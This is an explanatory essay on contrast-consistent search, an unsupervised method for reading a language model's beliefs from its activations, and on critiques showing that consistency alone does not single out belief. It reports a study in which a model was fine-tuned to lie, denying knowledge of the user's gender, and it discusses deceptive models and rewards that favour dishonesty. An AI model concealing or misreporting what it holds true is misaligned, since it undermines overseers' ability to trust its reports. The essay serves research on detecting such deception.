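# Can contrast-consistent search single out what a language model believes?

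## What contrast-consistent search does and what it was meant to find

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) gets yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal state, without using the text the model writes or any correct answers to learn from. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a step towards finding out what a model knows when its output is unreliable. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them has to be, so CCS searches the model's internal state for something that fits this pattern. Since 2023, critics have disputed whether it finds what the model believes.

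### Why not ask, and why not use labels

A language model learns by predicting text, and this training doesn't reward text for being true. A model that imitates people well will repeat their misconceptions. Training on human ratings has a related problem, since a model can earn good ratings despite errors that the raters miss. Burns and colleagues expected that making models larger would not be enough to fix these problems, because the training objective causes them.

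A model's output can differ, sometimes starkly, from what it holds true internally. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.6 27B to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing it. When the user asks for a first-person sentence in French, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine word forms. When the user asks outright, it writes the same thing in its reasoning but replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers could confirm this lie by reading the model's reasoning. Confirming a lie is harder when a model has no written reasoning that reveals it.

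*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model is then honest if its output matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. But this definition still relies on asking the model. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubt that a model asked about its beliefs consults any internal record of them, since it only has to produce a reply that fits its training.

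The alternative is to look inside the model. A model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In decoder-only models, such as the GPT and Llama families, information flows only forwards through the text, so only the activations at the end of the text can reflect a whole statement. A probe is a small classifier that takes only these activations as input and returns a score. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

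Researchers usually train a probe by running a few thousand statements through the model, labeling each one true or false, and adjusting the probe until its scores match the labels. But the labels record what people think, so they are wrong where people are mistaken and missing where people don't know the answer. Those are the questions on which a model's own view would be most useful.

Training on correct labels doesn't guarantee the right probe either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained labelled probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and got 82.6% accuracy on scientific facts the probes had not seen. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", probes with the same training got 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in negated ones.

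### From a question to two scores

CCS builds negation into its training by pairing each question with both "Yes" and "No", without requiring anyone to know which answer is true. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The experimenter runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token of each.

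Any two answers that exclude each other will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the 2022 paper's construction in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They read activations from Google's Gemma 3 at a supplied "Yes" or "No" to see how the model represents both answers, not just the one it would have given. CCS needs less human input than ordinary probing, but someone still has to find clear-cut questions, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as a remaining drawback.

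The two halves of a pair also differ in a way that has nothing to do with cats: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". This is their polarity, and a probe that read polarity alone would give the two halves opposite scores every time. To hide it, Burns and colleagues take the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract them from each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts with their own average. (They also rescale the numbers, which they found inessential.)

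An invented example with a single activation shows the effect. Suppose the activation is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and 1 for texts ending in "No", and that the model adds 0.5 if the text is true and subtracts 0.5 if it is false. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 5.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", while "Is 22+59=237?" gives 4.5 and 1.5. The average is 5 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". Subtracting each ending's average leaves +0.5 and −0.5 for the cat question, and −0.5 and +0.5 for the arithmetic question. These values depend only on whether the text is true. Real activations are messier, and the subtraction removes only the part of the ending's effect that is the same for every question.

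The probe then turns each text's activations into a score between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) stands for the activations after subtraction, θ for the probe's weights and b for a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the invented case, a weight of 6 and a constant of 0 would give the cat question scores of about 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", and the arithmetic question the reverse. Training has to find such a weight without being given the correct answer to either question.

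### The loss, and the answer it leaves open

It does so by minimising the sum of two penalties. The consistency loss is large when the two scores for a contrast pair don't add up to one:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

The confidence loss is large when neither score is close to zero:

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

A few pairs of scores, worked by hand:

| Score for "Yes" text | Score for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
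|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |

In theory, neither penalty is enough alone. A useless probe that answers 0.5 to everything has no consistency loss, and one that answers 0 to everything has no confidence loss. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on film reviews with each penalty removed in turn, and the confidence loss contributed more. Accuracy was 87% with both penalties, 81% with only the confidence loss, and 60% with only the consistency loss.

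The confidence loss also rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, so a probe that can only output one constant does best at 0.4 (a total loss of 0.20) instead of 0.5. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this in its experiments with a symmetric version that rewards both extremes equally.

Burns and colleagues average the total over all contrast pairs, minimise it from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question they average the two estimates that the probe gives of "Yes":

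½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 come to 0.8, which is above one half and so counts as "Yes".

The first two rows of the table have the same loss. Changing the weight in the invented case from 6 to −6 turns every score p into 1 − p, so the probe gives high scores to false texts, but its loss stays the same. Training sorts the texts into two groups but does not determine which group contains the true texts.

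Burns and colleagues tried both labelings on each test set and reported the better accuracy. This uses the correct answers to make one binary choice per test set, and it means that no score can fall below 50%. It raises chance performance only slightly, to an average of about 52% for coin-flipping on 400 questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also follows this practice when reporting CCS as a baseline.

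Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "22+59=237" in the other. If one group contains the true statements and the other the false ones, exactly one of these two statements is true, so "cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be false. The group in which the probe puts that conjunction is therefore the false one. This requires the model to handle conjunctions, and Burns and colleagues described it as possible in principle but did not rely on it for their results.

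### What the 2022 experiments found

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. It draws 1,000 examples from most datasets, using 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrases each task in about nine ways.

CCS had two main comparisons. One was the model's own answer with no worked examples in the prompt, known as zero-shot, after a calibration that shifts the threshold until half the answers fall on each side. The other was a labelled probe on the same activations, which serves as a rough ceiling. Accuracy in per cent:

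| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point gain over the model's own answers is modest, and T5 alone accounts for well over half of it. Still, it was surprising at the time that a probe trained on unlabelled activations could be this accurate. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across phrasings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

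GPT-J was the only decoder-only model of the six, and 61.7% is not much above the 50% expected from guessing. Later results on decoder-only models are better but vary widely by task. On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem got 99% on simple statements about cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, but 59% on picking the cause or effect of an event and 54% on judging whether one text implies another.

High accuracy might only mean that CCS recovers what the model was going to output anyway. Burns and colleagues presented evidence against this. Probes they trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, including tasks with quite different answer words, so the probes had learned more than a pattern specific to one dataset. They also tested CCS on a version of DeBERTa whose output should carry little information about the answer, with the label in the middle of the prompt instead of at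 the end. In that test, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for an adapted zero-shot method.

The test closest to the original motivation used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put questions with absurd answers before the real one (for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), hoping that the model would imitate them and answer wrongly while still "knowing" better. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

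This is the most suggestive result in the paper, but the paper also gives reasons for caution. On the other five models, the prefix changed zero-shot accuracy by about three points or less, and in two cases raised it, so they barely tested whether CCS stays accurate when a model's answers get worse. A prefix with *correct* answers had much the same effect on UnifiedQA, so its accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating false answers. The result also depended on where CCS was applied. CCS held up in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, but in the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as that of the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that actively lies, and they named this as a gap.

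These numbers are also hard to read as a measure of belief, because the experimenters scored CCS against answers that people already had. A probe that tracked what a well-informed person would say could score as well as one that tracked what the model holds true. Good accuracy also does not show that the consistency requirement is responsible for it, since principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, does almost as well on the same contrast pairs.

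The case for CCS as a detector of knowledge therefore depends on two claims by Burns and colleagues, that truth obeys certain rules of consistency and that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy" them. If so, a probe with a low loss has probably found the model's knowledge, or one of a few things that resemble it. Farquhar and colleagues identified the second claim as key to the method and rejected it, arguing that a great many other features satisfy the loss just as well.

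## The theoretical argument that consistency does not identify belief

Levinstein and Herrmann put the objection in its shortest form. Take any property P that a sentence can have, such as being commonly believed. Then for any sentence x:

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

The first term is the probability that x is true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. The second statement is the negation of the first, so their probabilities add up to one. The same holds for "true or commonly believed". A probe might therefore satisfy the consistency requirement by tracking truth, a combination of truth and common belief, or only what most people believe, and consistency alone doesn't show which.

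Levinstein and Herrmann call the question of whether language models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter". Some critics say models have none because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann think these critics confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor who cares only about profit may still need beliefs about companies to make money, and tracking the truth could help a model predict text in the same way.

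### Trying the argument on three questions

The identity is correct, but it supports some of their examples better than others. The questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22+59=237?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" illustrate this. The capital is Canberra, but suppose most people think it is Sydney. We also add an arbitrary mark by tossing a coin for each question, scoring the "Yes" text 1 for heads and the "No" text 1 for tails. Each cell below gives the "Yes" text's score, then the "No" text's score.

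| Question | True | Commonly believed | Coin toss | True and commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Is 22+59=237? | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Truth and the coin toss have a loss of zero on every question, and so does common belief wherever people have an opinion. Most people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and don't believe that it isn't, so applying the same property to both halves of the pair gives (1, 0). But most people believe neither that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even nor that it is odd, so common belief would give (0, 0) on that question.

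The property "true and commonly believed" fails the consistency test on the Sydney example. The "Yes" text is commonly believed but false, and the "No" text is true but not commonly believed, so both score 0 and the consistency loss is 1. The identity doesn't prevent this, because its second term is a different property, "x is false or not commonly believed". A probe that applied one property to both texts would score the "No" text by whether not-x is true and commonly believed. To follow the identity, a probe has to apply the conjunction to "Yes" texts and its denial to "No" texts, so it must also detect whether a text says "Yes" or "No".

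This is a gap in the example, but a small one in practice, because the conjunction incurs a loss only where popular opinion is wrong. If one training question in a hundred is a popular misconception, the conjunction's average loss is 0.01, which is within the range of 0.003 to 0.013 that Levinstein and Herrmann's own probes reached. An experimenter could fill the training set with misconceptions, but that would require knowing which popular beliefs are wrong, and CCS was supposed to work without that knowledge.

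### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version that doesn't depend on any particular example. Their first theorem takes an arbitrary yes-or-no feature h of the questions, which can be anything from the correct answer to a coin toss. Let the probe give the "Yes" text the score h(q) and the "No" text the score 1 − h(q). Both penalties then vanish:

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0

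min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because h is always 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is 0. The probe's averaged answer to each question is h(q) itself. The coin-toss column in the table is an instance of this construction. With n questions there are 2ⁿ such features, all with a perfect loss, and the correct answers are one of them. (A real probe ends in a sigmoid, so it can approach these scores but never quite reach them.)

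Trained probes are imperfect, and the second theorem covers them. Any probe can be made to give any desired list of answers by replacing each score p with 1 − p wherever its answer is not the desired one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, become 0.1 and 0.7. The pairs add up to 1.2 and 0.8, which are equally far from 1, so both have a consistency loss of 0.04. The symmetric confidence loss is the square of the smallest number among the two scores and their distances from 1. The replacement only reorders those four numbers, so this loss stays at 0.01. The probe's answer, however, moves from 0.8 to 0.2, which changes it from "Yes" to "No".

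The theorem requires the symmetric loss because the original loss favours low scores. Under the original loss, the swapped pair would have a total loss of 0.05 instead of 0.13.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that both theorems prove only that these probes exist. The probes may not be linear, and training may never find them. This limit is important because Burns and colleagues had made a claim about features *in a language model*, and most of the 2ⁿ functions are surely not represented in any model. The theorems still show that a low loss is no reason to think a probe has found knowledge unless something else (the model, the prompt, the training procedure) favours knowledge over its rivals. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that anything does.

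### When a linear probe can express a rival

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question's two texts, and some linear probes learned to sort the questions by that word. This seems surprising at first, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word. A probe that read only that word would give them the same score, and two equal scores produce a loss of at least 0.20.

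A probe with a low loss has to respond to the combination of word and polarity. It must give high scores to "Yes" with "Banana" and to "No" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations. Suppose the model has one activation for the word and another for polarity. No weighted sum of the two can produce these scores, because polarity would have to raise the score in banana texts and lower it in shed texts, and a single weight can't do both.

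It becomes easy if the model also has a third activation for the combination, say +1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and "No" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise. The probe can then put all its weight on that activation. Subtracting the average of each ending doesn't remove it, because half of the "Yes" texts have +1 and half have −1. The same is true of the "No" texts, so both averages are already zero.

A more thorough subtraction could not fix this, because truth is also a combination of polarity (whether the text says yes or no) and another feature, the right answer. "Are cats mammals? No" is false because the right answer is yes and the text says no. A preprocessing step that removed every such combination would also remove the truth of the text.

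Models might compute such combinations even for irrelevant words, because with separate directions for two yes-or-no facts and for their combination, a weighted sum can recover any yes-or-no function of the two. How generally models do this is an open question, but the banana result shows that it happens in that case. The probe's answer depends only on which half of the pair scores higher, so a linear probe can sort the words perfectly only if the difference between the two halves' activations depends on the word.

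For linear probes, the subtraction does exclude polarity on its own. After the subtraction, any weighted sum has the same average over "Yes" texts as over "No" texts, so it can't rank every "Yes" text above its "No" twin. Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that had learned to detect negation despite the subtraction, but the probes they give figures for had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they weren't linear and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

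### Could one list the rivals and pick the right one?

Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, has replied that there will be few rival features. On an ordinary question, it may help a model to compute whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true, but it helps little to compute what one particular celebrity would say. A researcher could then list the candidates by finding one feature with a low loss, then a second that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If there were eight candidates, choosing among them would take only three more bits of information.

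Some of those bits might come without labels, from questions that no human can answer. On these, a feature for human opinion should score near one half, while a feature for the model's belief should score near 0 or 1 if the model can answer. CCS is poorly suited to this test because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, its confidence loss pushes scores towards 0 or 1 regardless of how sure the model is. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead.

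Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that the list is short. Text on the internet comes from people with very different views, so features that represent what various political groups, cultures, famous people and superstitious people believe are useful for predicting it. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own. Adding more consistency requirements wouldn't help much, because a simulated person's beliefs would tend to satisfy those too.

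Nobody has counted these features, so the dispute is partly about how many to expect. Farquhar and colleagues offer as evidence that probes trained on prompts containing a character's opinion often predict that opinion. They note that the probe might be tracking what the character, Alice, thinks, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text. In either case, the prompt affects which features are present, so a list made for one prompt may be incomplete for another. The test with unanswerable questions also does not rule out a simulated expert who is confident and wrong.

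### What more logic would exclude

Besides the rule for negation, probability theory requires that no probability is negative, that a statement that is certain to be true has probability 1, and that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann grant that checking all of these rules would rule out some properties, but say that this "will not come close to isolating truth".

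Consistency rules out some ways of labelling sentences true or false. Tossing a separate coin for every sentence would soon produce inconsistent labels, since it would sometimes accept "cats are mammals and Sydney is the capital" while rejecting "cats are mammals". Majority opinion can also be inconsistent, though less often. Suppose one person believes both p and q, a second believes only p, and a third only q. Most of them believe p and most believe q, but only one believes "p and q".

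The consistency rules hold for the *share* of people who believe a statement, as long as each person is consistent. In the same example, two thirds of the people believe p, two thirds believe q, one third believe "p and q", and all three believe "p or q", as the rules require. The rules also hold for the beliefs of any one consistent person and for what is true in the world of a coherent novel. In general, k logically independent statements can be true or false in 2ᵏ ways. Each of these extends to a consistent set of answers about all the compound statements, and logic alone does not determine which one is actual.

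Adding more consistency rules might even make the search less likely to find the model's beliefs. Real beliefs are somewhat incoherent, and a model's probably are too. A search that rewarded perfect coherence could therefore select the more coherent views of a simulated logician over the model's own.

### What to require besides consistency

If coherence isn't enough, we can add other conditions. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

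Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the condition of use with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes accurate forecasts by reversing them. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses differently or doesn't use at all.

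Misrepresentation is the most contested of the three. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of the test for representation, arguing that it explains nothing on its own. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) find the requirement redundant for belief, because anything that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value.

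Their own proposal has four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the answers read from the representation are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the answers are consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "p and q".
- Uniformity: one way of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
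- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on it. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. The experimenter shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

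Requiring accuracy and use excludes the coin toss and the banana, but common belief is much harder to exclude, and expert opinion is harder still. "Accepted by the scientific community" is accurate on every question that has a settled answer, and it is fairly coherent and uniform across subjects. Using it would also help a model predict human writing. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that experimenters can test accuracy only on well-settled facts, where many properties other than truth coincide with truth. They hope that uniformity will let a probe that works on settled questions also work on open ones, but they cite evidence that truth directions differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

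Identifying belief therefore depends mostly on the use criterion, and they admit that no comprehensive test for it exists, because nobody understands how a model turns its beliefs into output. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they behave quite differently. Testing accuracy also requires correct answers to at least some questions, so a method that meets all four criteria is no longer label-free.

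### An impossibility result, and what it leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training the model to say what it believes instead. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they prove that a broad class of such attempts can't guarantee success. They define eliciting latent knowledge as designing a training strategy that produces a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs. "Latent" facts are those the developers can't observe directly. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer given the system's own model of the world and what it has observed. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call can therefore give an answer that is honest but not truthful.

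The proof represents the world as a causal diagram, with variables for facts, for the system's decisions and for its reward. It assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that the system is never mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The developers can choose the reward, the training data and the algorithm, but the reward can depend only on what the developers observe. A system is "robustly capable" if it behaves optimally for a given reward under every change in circumstances that the diagram allows.

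In this framework, a system that is capable enough, and has enough information to work out the answer, is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers encourages honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system ends up dishonest, because saying what the evaluator thinks earns the highest reward.

The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect and gets each one right. A system that reports whether the code is correct and a system that reports what the engineer would say then earn the same reward on every training example. They give different answers only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training strategy that does not favor one equally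 capable system over another may therefore produce either one.

The word "may" matters because Friedl and colleagues rule out only a guarantee of success. A strategy could still succeed by luck or because training happens to favour honest systems. As in the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, two candidates fit the training signal equally well, so something outside the signal has to decide between them.

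The result concerns feedback that depends only on a system's behaviour. It doesn't cover methods that read activations, including CCS, which gives the model no feedback. An honest system and one that imitates its evaluator could behave identically throughout training and still differ internally. Friedl and colleagues leave the use of interpretability methods to provide feedback for future work.

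## What experiments show the method finds

Many different probes could have a low loss, and which one training finds depends on the texts and the model. Researchers have studied this by examining trained probes and by planting features in the text.

### Sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on simple sentences about science and companies, paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used the same Llama model as for their labelled probes and took activations from its last layer (60) and two slightly earlier layers.

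| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are very low, but the accuracies are close to chance. About half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated ones are true, so a probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 on each group. The probes at layers 60 and 56 instead gave high scores to affirmative sentences and low scores to negated ones, so they had learned to detect negation. The probe at layer 52 picked up on some other feature, which was no better at predicting truth.

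Subtracting the averages could not be relied on to hide negation from these probes, because they had a hidden layer. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves what the subtraction achieves against linear ones: if two groups have the same average activations, no linear classifier can tell them apart with a lower average loss than a constant guess. (A linear probe could still sort most of the texts correctly if a few extreme outliers kept the averages equal.)

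The proof doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Suppose two activations are equal in affirmative sentences, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite in negated ones, either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four cases are equally common, each activation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the preprocessing changes nothing. No weighted sum separates the groups, but a probe with a hidden layer can identify every negated sentence by detecting whether the two signs match. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes nonlinear classifiers in its tests of concept removal for this reason.

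Levinstein and Herrmann tried other settings and got similar results. Their experiment shows that a probe can reach a very low loss while its accuracy stays near chance, but it is weaker evidence about the linear probes that Burns and colleagues used.

### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested linear probes on T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used in 2022; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger decoder-only model. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss. They compared CCS with PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, both applied to the difference between the activations for the two halves of each contrast pair.

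The first experiment added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means all sorted Chinchilla's activations by the sentiment of the review. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by the added word, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. A plot of the activations showed a strong grouping by word and a weaker one by sentiment, so the information about sentiment was still there.

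The methods did not always sort examples by the added word. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the word's effect, though some of its CCS probes still sorted by it.

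For a linear probe to sort by the word, the model has to represent the combination of word and polarity. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a direct test for such combinations in Llama-2-13B. The experimenter put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations, then subtracted the average representation of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the unnegated ones. A linear probe could no longer detect negation, but it could still read the combination of name and negation, even though the model has no obvious use for it. The effect may not be equally strong in every model, since a reader who tried a similar combination on another model got at most 75% accuracy.

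Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time almost all the CCS probes did so. The effect appeared after one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

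These probes may only be detecting whether two words match, so this experiment could be a subtler version of the banana one. If so, it would show little about whether CCS confuses a model's beliefs with a character's.

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion of the test text was implied rather than stated. The task was to choose between two topics for a short text, and in the prompt's worked examples, Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice did, but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, although Alice's view was visible as a separate grouping in the activations.

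Word matching can't explain this result, but the wording of the prompt might. One half of each pair ended with Alice saying "Choice 1", and the other with her saying "Choice 2". After a prompt in which she always gets companies wrong, she would be expected to give the wrong choice. A probe that matches her answers is therefore arguably right about the sentence it was given, even though it is wrong about the topic. The effect also appeared only in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes stayed accurate, and T5-11B's seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company, with or without the anti-capitalist examples.

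In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without planting a distracting feature. The first prompt simply asked whether an answer was true or false. The second began by instructing a Professor Smith to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third gave the same instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models, one of which, T5-11B, mostly stayed at chance.

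Farquhar and colleagues regard these instructions as irrelevant to what the model knows, so a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on them. Even if a warning about myths changes how clearly a model represents the right answer, an experimenter who doesn't know the answers would have no way to tell which prompt to trust.

Planted features are useful for showing that a method can go wrong, because the experimenter knows what the rival feature is and can measure how well the probe predicts it. But they don't show how often this happens on ordinary data, since few real datasets contain an unrelated word that splits the questions evenly and always appears in the same place. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) therefore uses more realistic rivals.

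Burns and colleagues trained only on datasets with a balanced mix of right answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can also fail on ordinary data when that balance is missing. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", for example, every "Yes" text would be true and every "No" text false, so subtracting each group's average would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Experimenters can't check the balance without knowing at least roughly how many of the right answers are "Yes".

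### Why prominence matters

Training favours prominent features even though the loss has no term for prominence. Suppose one activation tracks the right answer, with a value of +0.5 for one half of a pair and −0.5 for the other, while a second activation tracks a rival feature, with values of +2 and −2. A probe with a weight of 1 on the first activation gives scores of 0.62 and 0.38, while one with the same weight on the second gives 0.88 and 0.12. Both pairs of scores add to one, so neither has any consistency loss, but the confidence loss is 0.14 for the right answer and 0.014 for the rival.

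A weight of 4 on the first activation would make the two losses equal. But training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a step towards the larger activation usually lowers the loss faster. The random starting weights can still lead training to the feature with the smaller activation, which may be why CCS probes from different starting points so often disagreed in these experiments.

The test in which Schouten and Bloem removed one penalty at a time bears this out. Besides film reviews it covered four other datasets on which CCS works well, with 30 starting points for each version. Average accuracy in per cent:

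| Dataset | Both penalties | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

In the original explanation of CCS, the confidence loss only stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent that useless solution in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector so it couldn't shrink to zero and by removing the directions in which the training activations don't vary. With both changes, the consistency loss alone still got only 58% to 74%, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

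A probe can be consistent by using a direction in which the activations barely vary. Both halves of every pair then lie near zero, so both scores are close to 0.5 and add up to about one. The confidence loss instead steers training towards directions with high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the main directions of variation. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one).

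### How much the consistency requirement adds

PCA, which looks only for variance, does nearly as well as CCS, as we would expect if variance matters this much. In the 2022 experiments, PCA on the differences between contrast pairs averaged 69.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons (2023), who observed that such standard methods are 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Much of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs.

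In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Some of this agreement could arise because the same questions are hard for both methods, but the agreement fits the idea that they usually pick up the same feature.

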